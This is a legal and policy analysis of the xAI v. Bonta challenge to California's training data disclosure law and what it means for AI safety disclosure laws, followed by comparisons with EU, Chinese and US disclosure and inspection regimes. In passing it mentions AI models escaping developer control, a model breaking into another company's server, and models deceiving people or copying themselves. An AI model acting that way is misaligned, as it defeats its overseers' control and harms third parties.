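A win for xAI on free speech grounds could weaken laws that make AI companies publish safety information. A win on its other arguments, about trade secrets and vagueness, would do those laws much less harm. In xAI v. Bonta, the company wants the courts to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's training data law, against it. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

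The case directly tests whether rulings on data disclosure laws can set precedents for safety disclosure laws. Even a win for California might do little to protect safety disclosure laws, because the judges could uphold AB 2013 for reasons that do not apply to them.

### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system and makes it publicly available to Californians, even for free. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

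The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve required topics, which fall into five groups:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Contents:** the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types.
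- **Rights and privacy:** whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
- **Purpose:** how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.
- **History:** when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

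The duty began on 1 January 2026 but covers systems released since 1 January 2022, almost three years before the governor signed the law. The duty has no exemption for trade secrets (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

As written, AB 2013 fills two gaps in the EU rules. One is the AI Act's one-third threshold, which means most companies that fine-tune someone else's model don't have to record the new data. California counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification whenever it materially changes what the system can do or how well it performs, so a company that fine-tuned a public model on virology protocols would probably have to describe those protocols.

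The other gap concerns filtering. The EU template excludes choices about which lawful data to keep, whereas California requires developers to disclose any cleaning or modification and the reason for it. Larkfield, the invented company that removed half of its virology papers, would have to mention the filter if Californians could use its model. But a sentence saying it removed "some content for safety" might be enough.

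The summaries companies have published are about that general. OpenAI's summary, which covers all its systems, lists public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. The summary adds little to the sentence OpenAI published about GPT-5. xAI also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Anthropic had published its summary by January 2026, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a document as general as Anthropic's or OpenAI's to contain a trade secret.

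xAI's lawyers cite its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* as its data disclosure. California's safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, so xAI seems to have used one document for both laws. SB 53 would have required a framework even without the training data law.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. Officials receive the same summary as everyone else, because the law does not give them a confidential file like the AI Act's technical documentation.

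### How the safety laws differ

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act aim to prevent catastrophes and apply to far fewer companies than AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as laws whose transparency measures the xAI case could affect.

| Law | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
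| AB 2013 | A summary of training data | The public | No exemption |
| SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public | Exempt |
| SB 53 | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Officials receive the reports in confidence |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | The public | Exempt |
| RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | New York state officials | Exempt |

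Under SB 53, a developer may remove a trade secret from a published document only if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. This gives California officials a way to find out that something is missing, which AB 2013 does not.

The safety laws also require more judgement from developers than the training data law does. A developer can state when it collected its data without taking a position on anything, but in a safety framework it has to explain which catastrophes it considers plausible, how it would recognise a dangerous model and what it would do about one. This difference makes the safety laws easier to defend against one of xAI's arguments and harder to defend against another.

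### The case so far

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began. It published its limited disclosure the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the lawsuit continued.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block the law while the case proceeds. A company seeking such an order must show that it is likely to win, so the refusal does not establish that the law is constitutional. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge also rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company.

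xAI appealed, describing the decision as "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Judge Bernal paused the rest of the case, and AB 2013 remains in force. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is weak evidence of how she will vote, because judges often press a side they end up supporting.

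The lawsuit concerns only AB 2013, but Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026) reports that xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April, so the company is willing to challenge more than one state's rules. xAI signed only part of the EU code of practice, which suggests that it objects less to safety rules. Another company could still use xAI's arguments against SB 53.

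### Would disclosure take xAI's property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret, that trade secrets are property, and that publishing a trade secret destroys it.

The Supreme Court accepted the second step in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to federal regulators. The Court held that disclosing data the government had promised to keep confidential could be a taking of the company's property. It found no taking for data submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, because the company then knew that selling its product could mean having the data disclosed.

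xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives an example of what a competitor could learn. Many developers train on text from court websites, but one might also discover that Justia, a free legal website, has useful material that the others lack. If that developer has to name its sources, its competitors can copy the same pages the next day. The developer paid to find out which data works, and they get the answer for nothing.

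xAI makes this argument in two forms. The more ambitious form is that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, whatever its benefits, because it removes the owner's right to keep others out. Hattingh knows of no successful claim of this kind about trade secrets. Such claims usually involve physical property, such as land that the government takes for a road. AB 2013 would also end the secret instead of handing it to a new owner, which fits the doctrine awkwardly.

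The more conventional form relies on Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York (1978), in which the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding when a regulation amounts to a taking.

Disclosure would have to cause xAI substantial economic harm. Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued mostly in hypotheticals. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and never stated that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI may find it hard to be more specific in a public lawsuit without revealing the secret, though courts can receive such evidence under seal.

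xAI's later conduct also weakens this point. By August 2026 it had published summaries of its training content under the AI Act, and anything those summaries reveal is no longer secret in California. They omit the list of crawled domains, so xAI can still claim that its detailed sources are secret.

On the character of the law, xAI relies on Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of cigarette brands public. The lead opinion held that a state that destroys valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". xAI can reasonably ask why California may require disclosures about a chatbot's training data if Massachusetts could not publish cigarette ingredients on that basis.

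Hattingh answers that researchers and journalists can use training data summaries even if most consumers never read them. For example, knowing the sources helps outsiders assess the risks of data poisoning and contaminated tests. He concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might serve part of this interest. That is a strong point for xAI because AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark anything as confidential.

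**Reasonable expectations.** xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, so the company could not have planned for the law. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was in its infancy in 2023, so no developer could reasonably assume that its data would stay unregulated. Hattingh adds that California already requires disclosures about products such as pesticides and cookware.

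Under the reasoning in Monsanto, xAI's claim is strongest for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the governor signed the law, and weakest for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released afterward. California can normally argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company can avoid by staying out, but that argument fails for models the company has already released there. A court could therefore accept part of the claim by limiting the duty to newer models. This would do little to weaken safety oversight, because the older models are no longer at the frontier.

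#### Why the safety laws are safer from this claim

Hattingh gives two reasons to expect SB 53 and the RAISE Act to survive a similar challenge. Both laws serve a more urgent public interest, since they aim to prevent large loss of life and damage in the billions of dollars. They also exempt trade secrets, so a developer can withhold the information that would otherwise support its claim.

xAI's own motion supports the first reason. It criticises AB 2013 because the law "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers". A company that later challenged SB 53 could not easily use that criticism, because SB 53 is mainly about dangers.

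The exemption has a drawback, which Hattingh also acknowledges. If a laboratory has an unusually good method for testing whether its model can help someone make a virus, that method may well be a trade secret. The public version of the laboratory's framework could then omit the evidence that outsiders most need to judge the model. A law that is easy to defend against a takings claim may therefore give the public less information.

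If xAI won on trade secrets, legislators could respond by adding an exemption to AB 2013 or by requiring developers to give the details to a state agency in confidence. The second option would be less useful to artists and journalists, but closer to the AI Act's technical documentation requirement. A defeat for California on this ground might therefore lead to a law that is better for safety oversight, if the legislature chose to write one.

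### Is California forcing xAI to speak?

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak, and this covers both facts and opinions. Governments still require companies to disclose many facts, such as the ingredients in packaged food. To decide whether such a requirement is lawful, courts choose how strictly to review it, and that choice often determines the outcome.

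| Level of review | What the state must show | Position in the xAI case | Likely effect on safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule tightly fitted to it | xAI asks for this | Companies could challenge published frameworks and model reports, and the state would have to prove that each requirement was needed |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied this | The laws could survive, but companies would have better grounds to sue and delay them |
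| Zauderer review | Factual, uncontroversial information that reasonably serves a substantial interest without an undue burden | California asks for this | Factual disclosures would be fairly secure, but contested judgements about risk might not qualify |

The most lenient test is named after Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to disclose that clients might have to pay some costs. Intermediate scrutiny comes from Central Hudson (1980), which concerned a ban on advertising by an electricity company. Both tests apply to commercial speech. A law that compels noncommercial speech usually faces strict scrutiny.

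xAI argues that AB 2013 deserves strict scrutiny because it dictates what a developer must talk about. It cites X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial subjects. It also argues that California is favouring some viewpoints, because the law exempts systems for aircraft and national security and because supporters promoted it as a way to find bias in training data.

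The viewpoint discrimination claim is the weaker part of the lawsuit. Judge Bernal noted that the passage about bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator. The law's exemption for aircraft software also has an obvious explanation unrelated to viewpoint.

xAI's argument about usefulness is more serious. It argues that people choose a model by how well it works, and that test results help them more than a list of datasets. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports that xAI accuses California of relying only on "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had acknowledged is not a sufficient interest.

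In its strongest form, xAI's case is that a summary vague enough to protect secrets gives consumers almost no information, so the state has little reason to compel it, while a summary detailed enough to be useful helps competitors. OpenAI's California disclosure makes the point about vague summaries plausible.

The judge answered that some information falls between the two. A doctor may want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical literature, and the developer can answer without naming any journals. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people facts about a product they might use. But he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning after both sides produce more evidence, particularly if the law requires more than consumers need.

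California wants the Ninth Circuit to treat the summaries as "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. Its brief argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate information about a product to circulate (summarised in Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). This support matters because a free speech group might have been expected to side with the company.

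#### The warning about other transparency laws

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit organisation focused on the risks of new technology, filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief warns that the court's reasoning, "not merely its result", will shape the law on AI governance. If the judges held that companies may refuse to publish facts about their products unless the disclosure law survives strict scrutiny, lawyers could cite that holding against almost any disclosure rule.

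xAI does not need such a sweeping win to affect the safety laws. LawAI, the research organisation that published Hattingh's analysis, examines a narrower argument, that Zauderer covers only rules against misleading advertising or speech that proposes a sale. A safety framework does neither, so this reading would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. It would also threaten disclosure rules in other industries, which is a reason to expect judges to be cautious. The Ninth Circuit has already rejected the limit to misleading advertising in a case about mobile phone warnings.

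Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can delay a law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on the nonprofit's brief, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could lead to AI laws being suspended and restored unpredictably. Several frontier models could be released during a six-month suspension. The risk of delay is greater under intermediate scrutiny than under Zauderer, because the parties have more to argue about and need more evidence.

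The people giving the warning think xAI will probably lose, but they worry about how much damage a win would do. Rashkovich expects the courts to favour California, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low". They also have a reason to stress the danger, since they want courts and donors to pay attention.

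The damage would also be limited geographically. A Ninth Circuit decision binds federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied Zauderer beyond misleading advertising, for instance to labels on products that contain mercury. A judge there could uphold the RAISE Act even after a broad win for xAI. Unless the Supreme Court took up the question for the whole country, the immediate threat would be to SB 53.

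#### Why a win for California might not protect SB 53

Judge Bernal upheld AB 2013, for now, because the summaries it requires help people choose between products. The same reasoning covers only part of SB 53. A report on a new model's abilities and limits may help customers, but an account of how a company would stop an unreleased model from escaping its control mainly helps the wider public. A court could decide that such an account is not commercial speech.

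Safety disclosures may also fail the requirement that information be "uncontroversial". In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply Zauderer to a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In X Corp. the court objected to a law that would make companies reveal their opinions on disputed subjects, and a framework that ranks catastrophic risks also reveals a company's opinions.

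SB 53 can be defended fairly well against this objection. The glyphosate rule dictated what companies had to say, whereas SB 53 lets each developer describe its practices in its own words. A developer that thinks a risk is exaggerated can say so in its framework. Many developers also published safety frameworks before any law required them, which suggests that the burden is modest. However, a company that speaks voluntarily can still object to being forced to speak.

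If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 only because dataset summaries are factual and help consumers, the ruling will be a limited precedent for supporters of safety disclosure laws such as SB 53. A ruling that public safety can also justify disclosure would help them more. The nonprofit's brief asks the court to recognise state interests beyond consumer protection.

MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes the argument of AI researchers who support California that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, which can conceal problems such as leaked test questions. If the judges adopted that reasoning, they would be treating data disclosure as part of checking whether a model is safe, and their ruling would be a considerably stronger precedent for cases about safety disclosure laws.

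### Is the law too vague?

xAI's last claim is that a developer cannot tell what AB 2013 requires. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended. A developer also cannot tell whether a high-level summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". Due process requires a law to give fair notice, and xAI argues that a nervous company will disclose too much to be safe.

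The judge was not convinced, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. He thought the twelve topics made the duty reasonably clear, even though the list is not complete. But he left some questions for later, including whether the law covers all data used in development or only data used in training.

This claim threatens the safety laws least because it depends on the wording of AB 2013. A legislature could fix the problem by defining the terms or publishing a template, as the European Commission did. The EU template also shows that more precise rules can lead to less disclosure, because a developer that knows it must list only the top 10% of domains has little reason to list more.

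### What the climate ruling adds

On 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit decided a case that resembles a challenge to the safety laws more closely. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued over two California climate laws, partly on the ground that they compelled speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

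| What a company must report | Result |
|---|---|
| Emissions from sources it owns or controls | The state may enforce the duty |
| Emissions from energy it buys, such as electricity | The state may enforce the duty |
| Other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers and customers | Likely unconstitutional, and paused |
| Climate-related financial risks | Likely unconstitutional, and paused |

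Like Judge Bernal's order, this was a preliminary decision about who is likely to win. But it is a published appeals court opinion, so the judges in the xAI case must follow any legal rule it sets unless a higher authority overturns it.

The result suggests that the factual data summaries required by AB 2013 are legally safer than the risk assessments central to SB 53. A developer that reports the size of its datasets or the dates of collection is stating facts about its own activities, as a factory does when it reports how much gas it burned. An explanation of which catastrophes its models might cause is a forecast, like a company's description of how climate change might affect its business.

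The comparison is inferred from the duties that survived, and the treatment of indirect emissions complicates it. A supplier's emissions are facts, even if they are hard to estimate, so the distinction between facts and opinions does not fully explain the result. Another possible distinction is between what a company knows about itself and what it must find out from others.

That second line would make parts of AB 2013 harder to defend. A developer knows when it downloaded a collection of web pages, but may not know whether the collection contains personal information or copyrighted photographs. It could also argue that explaining how each dataset serves the system's purpose requires judgement. xAI has focused on the questions about purpose in its appeal. The court could suspend the requirements on those topics and leave the others in force, just as it separated a company's own emissions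 from its suppliers'.

Some parts of SB 53 would also be easier to defend than others. A report that a model broke into another company's server is a factual account of the developer's own conduct, and it goes to officials in confidence. The published framework is more open to challenge because it is public and contains many predictions. California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a more important interest than informing investors about climate risk, and that argument would matter most if the court applied strict scrutiny.

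To reduce this risk, a legislature could move the contested judgements from public documents to confidential reports. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to address the public directly, and under the precedent he followed, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi (2025), courts are more suspicious of such duties than of duties to report to the government. Stolfi upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report price information to an agency, which withholds confidential trade secrets. Reporting to officials does not guarantee that a law will survive, though, because the social media companies in X Corp. also sent their reports to the state, which was supposed to publish them.

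## Have disclosure duties elsewhere grown into inspection?

Disclosure duties have rarely grown into inspection unless a legislature or a court added the power to check. The clearest case of growth is US securities law, where the change took almost 70 years and came after a series of accounting frauds. The EU's Digital Services Act and China's rules for generative AI gave officials strong powers from the start, so they show more about how disclosure and inspection work together than about how one leads to the other. The US register of toxic releases has lasted for decades with little checking of its figures. A US rule on conflict minerals lost most of its planned checks. In copyright lawsuits, plaintiffs' experts have searched AI companies' training data under secure conditions.

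| Regime | What companies disclose | Who can check it | Did inspection follow? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, advertising records, data for researchers | The Commission, auditors, researchers | The powers came with the law | Legislators planned for it |
| China's generative AI rules | Training data checks and test results, to the state | The internet regulator | Yes, before public launch | State control of online information |
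| Toxics Release Inventory | Chemical releases from each site | Officials, campaigners, neighbours | Little routine checking of figures | The law lets plants estimate |
| US securities law | Company accounts | Auditors, regulators, investors | Yes, in stages | Frauds that exposed false accounts |
| Conflict minerals rule | The origin of four minerals | Private auditors, in a few cases | No | A court defeat and a regulator's retreat |
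| Copyright lawsuits | Training datasets, in confidence | Plaintiffs' experts | Yes, case by case | A legal claim that made the data relevant |

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph calls it the closest precedent for the AI Office's work, since the Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act. But he notes that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

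The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU population visits each month. These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, undergo independent audits, publish a repository of advertisements, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can also inspect a platform's premises. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum for GPAI model providers.

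The data access rule in the EU's Digital Services Act has no counterpart in the AI Act's data duties. It lets eligible researchers study data that a platform has made public, and since October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority can also apply for unpublished data. In conference notes titled *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) calls the arrangement helpful but imperfect.

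#### Did the Commission punish secrecy first?

On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, on the social network X for transparency failures and deceptive design. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the law. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) describes three breaches. X misled users by selling its blue checkmark without verifying the buyers. Its advertising repository contained incorrect information and was hard to use. X also made it hard for researchers to get data.

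The fine was smaller than observers had expected, and the Commission did not base it on the revenue of Elon Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

The next two fines were for poor handling of systemic risk. Both went to Chinese online marketplaces and both were larger.

| Company | Case opened | Subject | Outcome |
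|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (Lite app) | April 2024 | Launching a rewards scheme without assessing its risks | Binding commitment to withdraw the scheme, August 2024 |
| X | December 2023 | Deceptive checkmark, advertising records, researcher access | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Temu | October 2024 | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Failure to assess and reduce the risk from illegal products | Commitments, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 |

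The Commission fined a company for poor transparency almost six months before it fined one over systemic risk. But it had already closed the TikTok Lite case, which was about risk. Corder (2026) also reports, in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, that the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments in June 2025. The X case took about two years, longer than the Temu case, so transparency breaches are not necessarily quicker to prove.

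The first fine, against X, did not lead to the later ones. The Commission had already been investigating Temu and AliExpress for more than a year when it fined X, and it did not need X's advertising records to judge whether a marketplace sold dangerous toys. The Commission is still investigating X over the risk that the Grok chatbot produced sexual images of people without their consent. Nothing in the December decision suggests that it had to address the researchers' missing data first.

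#### How a written report became evidence

The Temu case is a better example of disclosure helping an inspection. The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act* notes that it led to the second DSA fine. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that officials sent Temu two formal requests for information in 2024 before opening proceedings. They had the company's own risk assessment, which relied on general facts about online shopping and contained too little about Temu itself.

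An independent testing organisation then bought goods from Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities also supplied data. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products.

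Temu's report was useful because it contained a claim that officials could test without Temu's help, by ordering products from its website. Claims about training data are harder to test because officials can't get samples of the data that way.

Annual reports also build a record over time. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements, some with AI-generated images of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission pointed out that Meta had identified this risk, which then remained largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. With only one report, officials would have found it harder to argue that Meta had failed to learn from experience. Meta can still contest the finding.

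*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argues that risk assessments are becoming a central enforcement tool. The Temu and Meta cases support this. But a DSA risk assessment is much more like the model reports that AI developers write under their safety duties than like a list of scraped websites. The DSA record is therefore good evidence for requiring companies to write down their safety reasoning, but weaker evidence for training data disclosure duties.

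#### Audits and their limits

An auditor's finding does not force a company to change. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. The audit gave regulators a clear outside assessment, but only they could enforce compliance.

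Published figures can also be hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all of it if the total were 80 million videos, but only about one in ten if it were 800 million.

The remedy for X also depends on an audit. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising repository, process researchers' applications faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public data. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the proposed audit inadequate and the whole plan therefore insufficient. The Commission clarified several points and gave X six months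 to carry out the plan. Researchers may wait until January 2027 for the full improvements, three years after the case began.

X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A modest penalty, partly for withholding data, drew in a foreign government. Officials who hope transparency rules will be an uncontroversial way to start supervising a powerful company should therefore expect resistance.

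Meanwhile, the Commission has kept working on risk cases. In October it backed Temu's plan to correct its breach (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026), and in November it demanded that TikTok change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large search engines, an odd label that Bruns attributes to the lack of a category for AI platforms. ChatGPT must now meet the DSA's duties on risk assessment, audits and researcher access. These duties concern the service people use, so they may reveal little about how OpenAI trained the model. They also did not arise from the AI Act's data duties, because the Commission designates services by their number of users.

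### China's data checks before launch

China has linked training data review to permission to launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

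China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can inspect providers together with other authorities. On request, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithm works. It must also give officials the technical help they need. The EU's AI Office can request similar information, but a European provider doesn't have to submit it before releasing a model.

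A technical document from February 2024 gives the assessment numerical pass marks. A national standard built on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider checks its training data and its model in several ways:

- **Before using a source:** the provider samples it, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
- **Human review of the corpus:** people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
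- **Automated review of the corpus:** software checks at least 10% of the collection by keywords or classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.
- **Answers:** the model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

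The last test prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything.

The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to, then submits the results to the regulator's local office. Officials also do their own testing. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had visited AI companies' offices to test models, and that one company failed its first attempt and did not learn exactly why. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.

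This is inspection before launch, but much of it serves political control. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". An item of training data fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. The first group of risks includes subverting state power and damaging national unity, and others cover discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. A history book about the 1989 Tiananmen protests could therefore count against a dataset, while a lawful paper on making viruses more transmissible might not.

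Such a sample would reveal little about biological danger in the training data of Larkfield, an invented company, because only 0.025% of that data is virology. If the documents were all about the same length, a random sample of 4,000 would contain about one virology paper. The automated check would cover around 300 million tokens of virology, but the software would flag them only if someone had set it to look for virology.

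The 2024 document advised providers to pay attention to frontier dangers, namely that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of them. A regulator could add tests for these dangers to the same procedure, and this possibility is the strongest support that China's rules give to the foothold claim.

However, the procedure did not grow out of disclosure. China had required security assessments from online services that could influence public opinion since 2018, and it created a register of recommendation algorithms in 2022. Officials already controlled who could offer such services, and they extended that control to training data. European disclosure duties would have to develop in the opposite direction, from describing training data to controlling the release of models.

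### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The following August a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Many Americans realised that they did not know what the factories near them stored or released. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

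Plants above certain sizes must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures. Campaigners used them to rank local polluters, and newspapers printed the rankings.

In 1995 James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies named in the inventory's first data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data came out. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals that the inventory had covered from the start fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

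It is less certain how much of that fall was real or caused by disclosure. Companies faced other pressures in the same years, including stricter air pollution law. The reporting thresholds also distort the figures. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent in one year and releases 8,000, then uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases about 7,500. In the second year it is below the 10,000-pound threshold for using a chemical, so it no longer has to report. The inventory then records a fall of 8,000 pounds, although releases fell by only about 500. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

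The EU template has a similar weakness. If a public dataset's share of a company's public data falls from 3.1% to 2.9%, the company can stop naming it in the summary, even though the model learns almost as much from it as before.

Some plants probably also reported false or careless figures. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the inventory with readings from EPA air monitors and found that reported emissions of some chemicals had fallen much more than the monitor readings had. They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers, because large sets of measurements usually contain more numbers beginning with 1 than with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggested that plants were not measuring accurately.

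Yet the 1986 law did not lead to routine inspection of the figures. It lets plants use reasonable estimates when they have no measurements, and does not require them to install monitors. The EPA can inspect plants, question suspicious figures and fine companies that fail to report, but it does not measure each plant's releases to check the figures reported.

The inventory grew in other ways. In 1990 Congress added information about recycling and waste reduction, and the reported totals strengthened the case for tougher rules on toxic air pollution that year. Campaigners and members of Congress also protected the inventory from cuts. The EPA let more plants file a shorter form in 2006, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. Public data can therefore build support for separate safety rules even if nobody inspects the data. This supports the precedent route better than the idea that disclosure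 leads to inspections inside companies.

### How securities filings came to have inspectors

After the 1929 stock market crash, Congress made companies that sold securities to the public publish information about their business. The Securities Act of 1933 required an independent accountant to certify their accounts, and a 1934 law created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. The system therefore included outside checks from the start, but they were shallow.

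In 1938, a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins exposed how shallow audits were. Its managers had invented warehouses full of goods and customers who owed money. About $19 million of the company's reported $87 million in assets did not exist. The auditors had examined the paperwork without visiting the warehouses or writing to the customers. The accounting profession then made both checks standard.

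The AI Office has no routine for checking a developer's description of its training data against the data itself, much as auditors before 1938 did not routinely check McKesson's paperwork against the stock in its warehouses.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in a network of related companies. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and so had strong reasons to keep its client happy. Large accounting firms reviewed each other's work at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review weeks after Enron's collapse.

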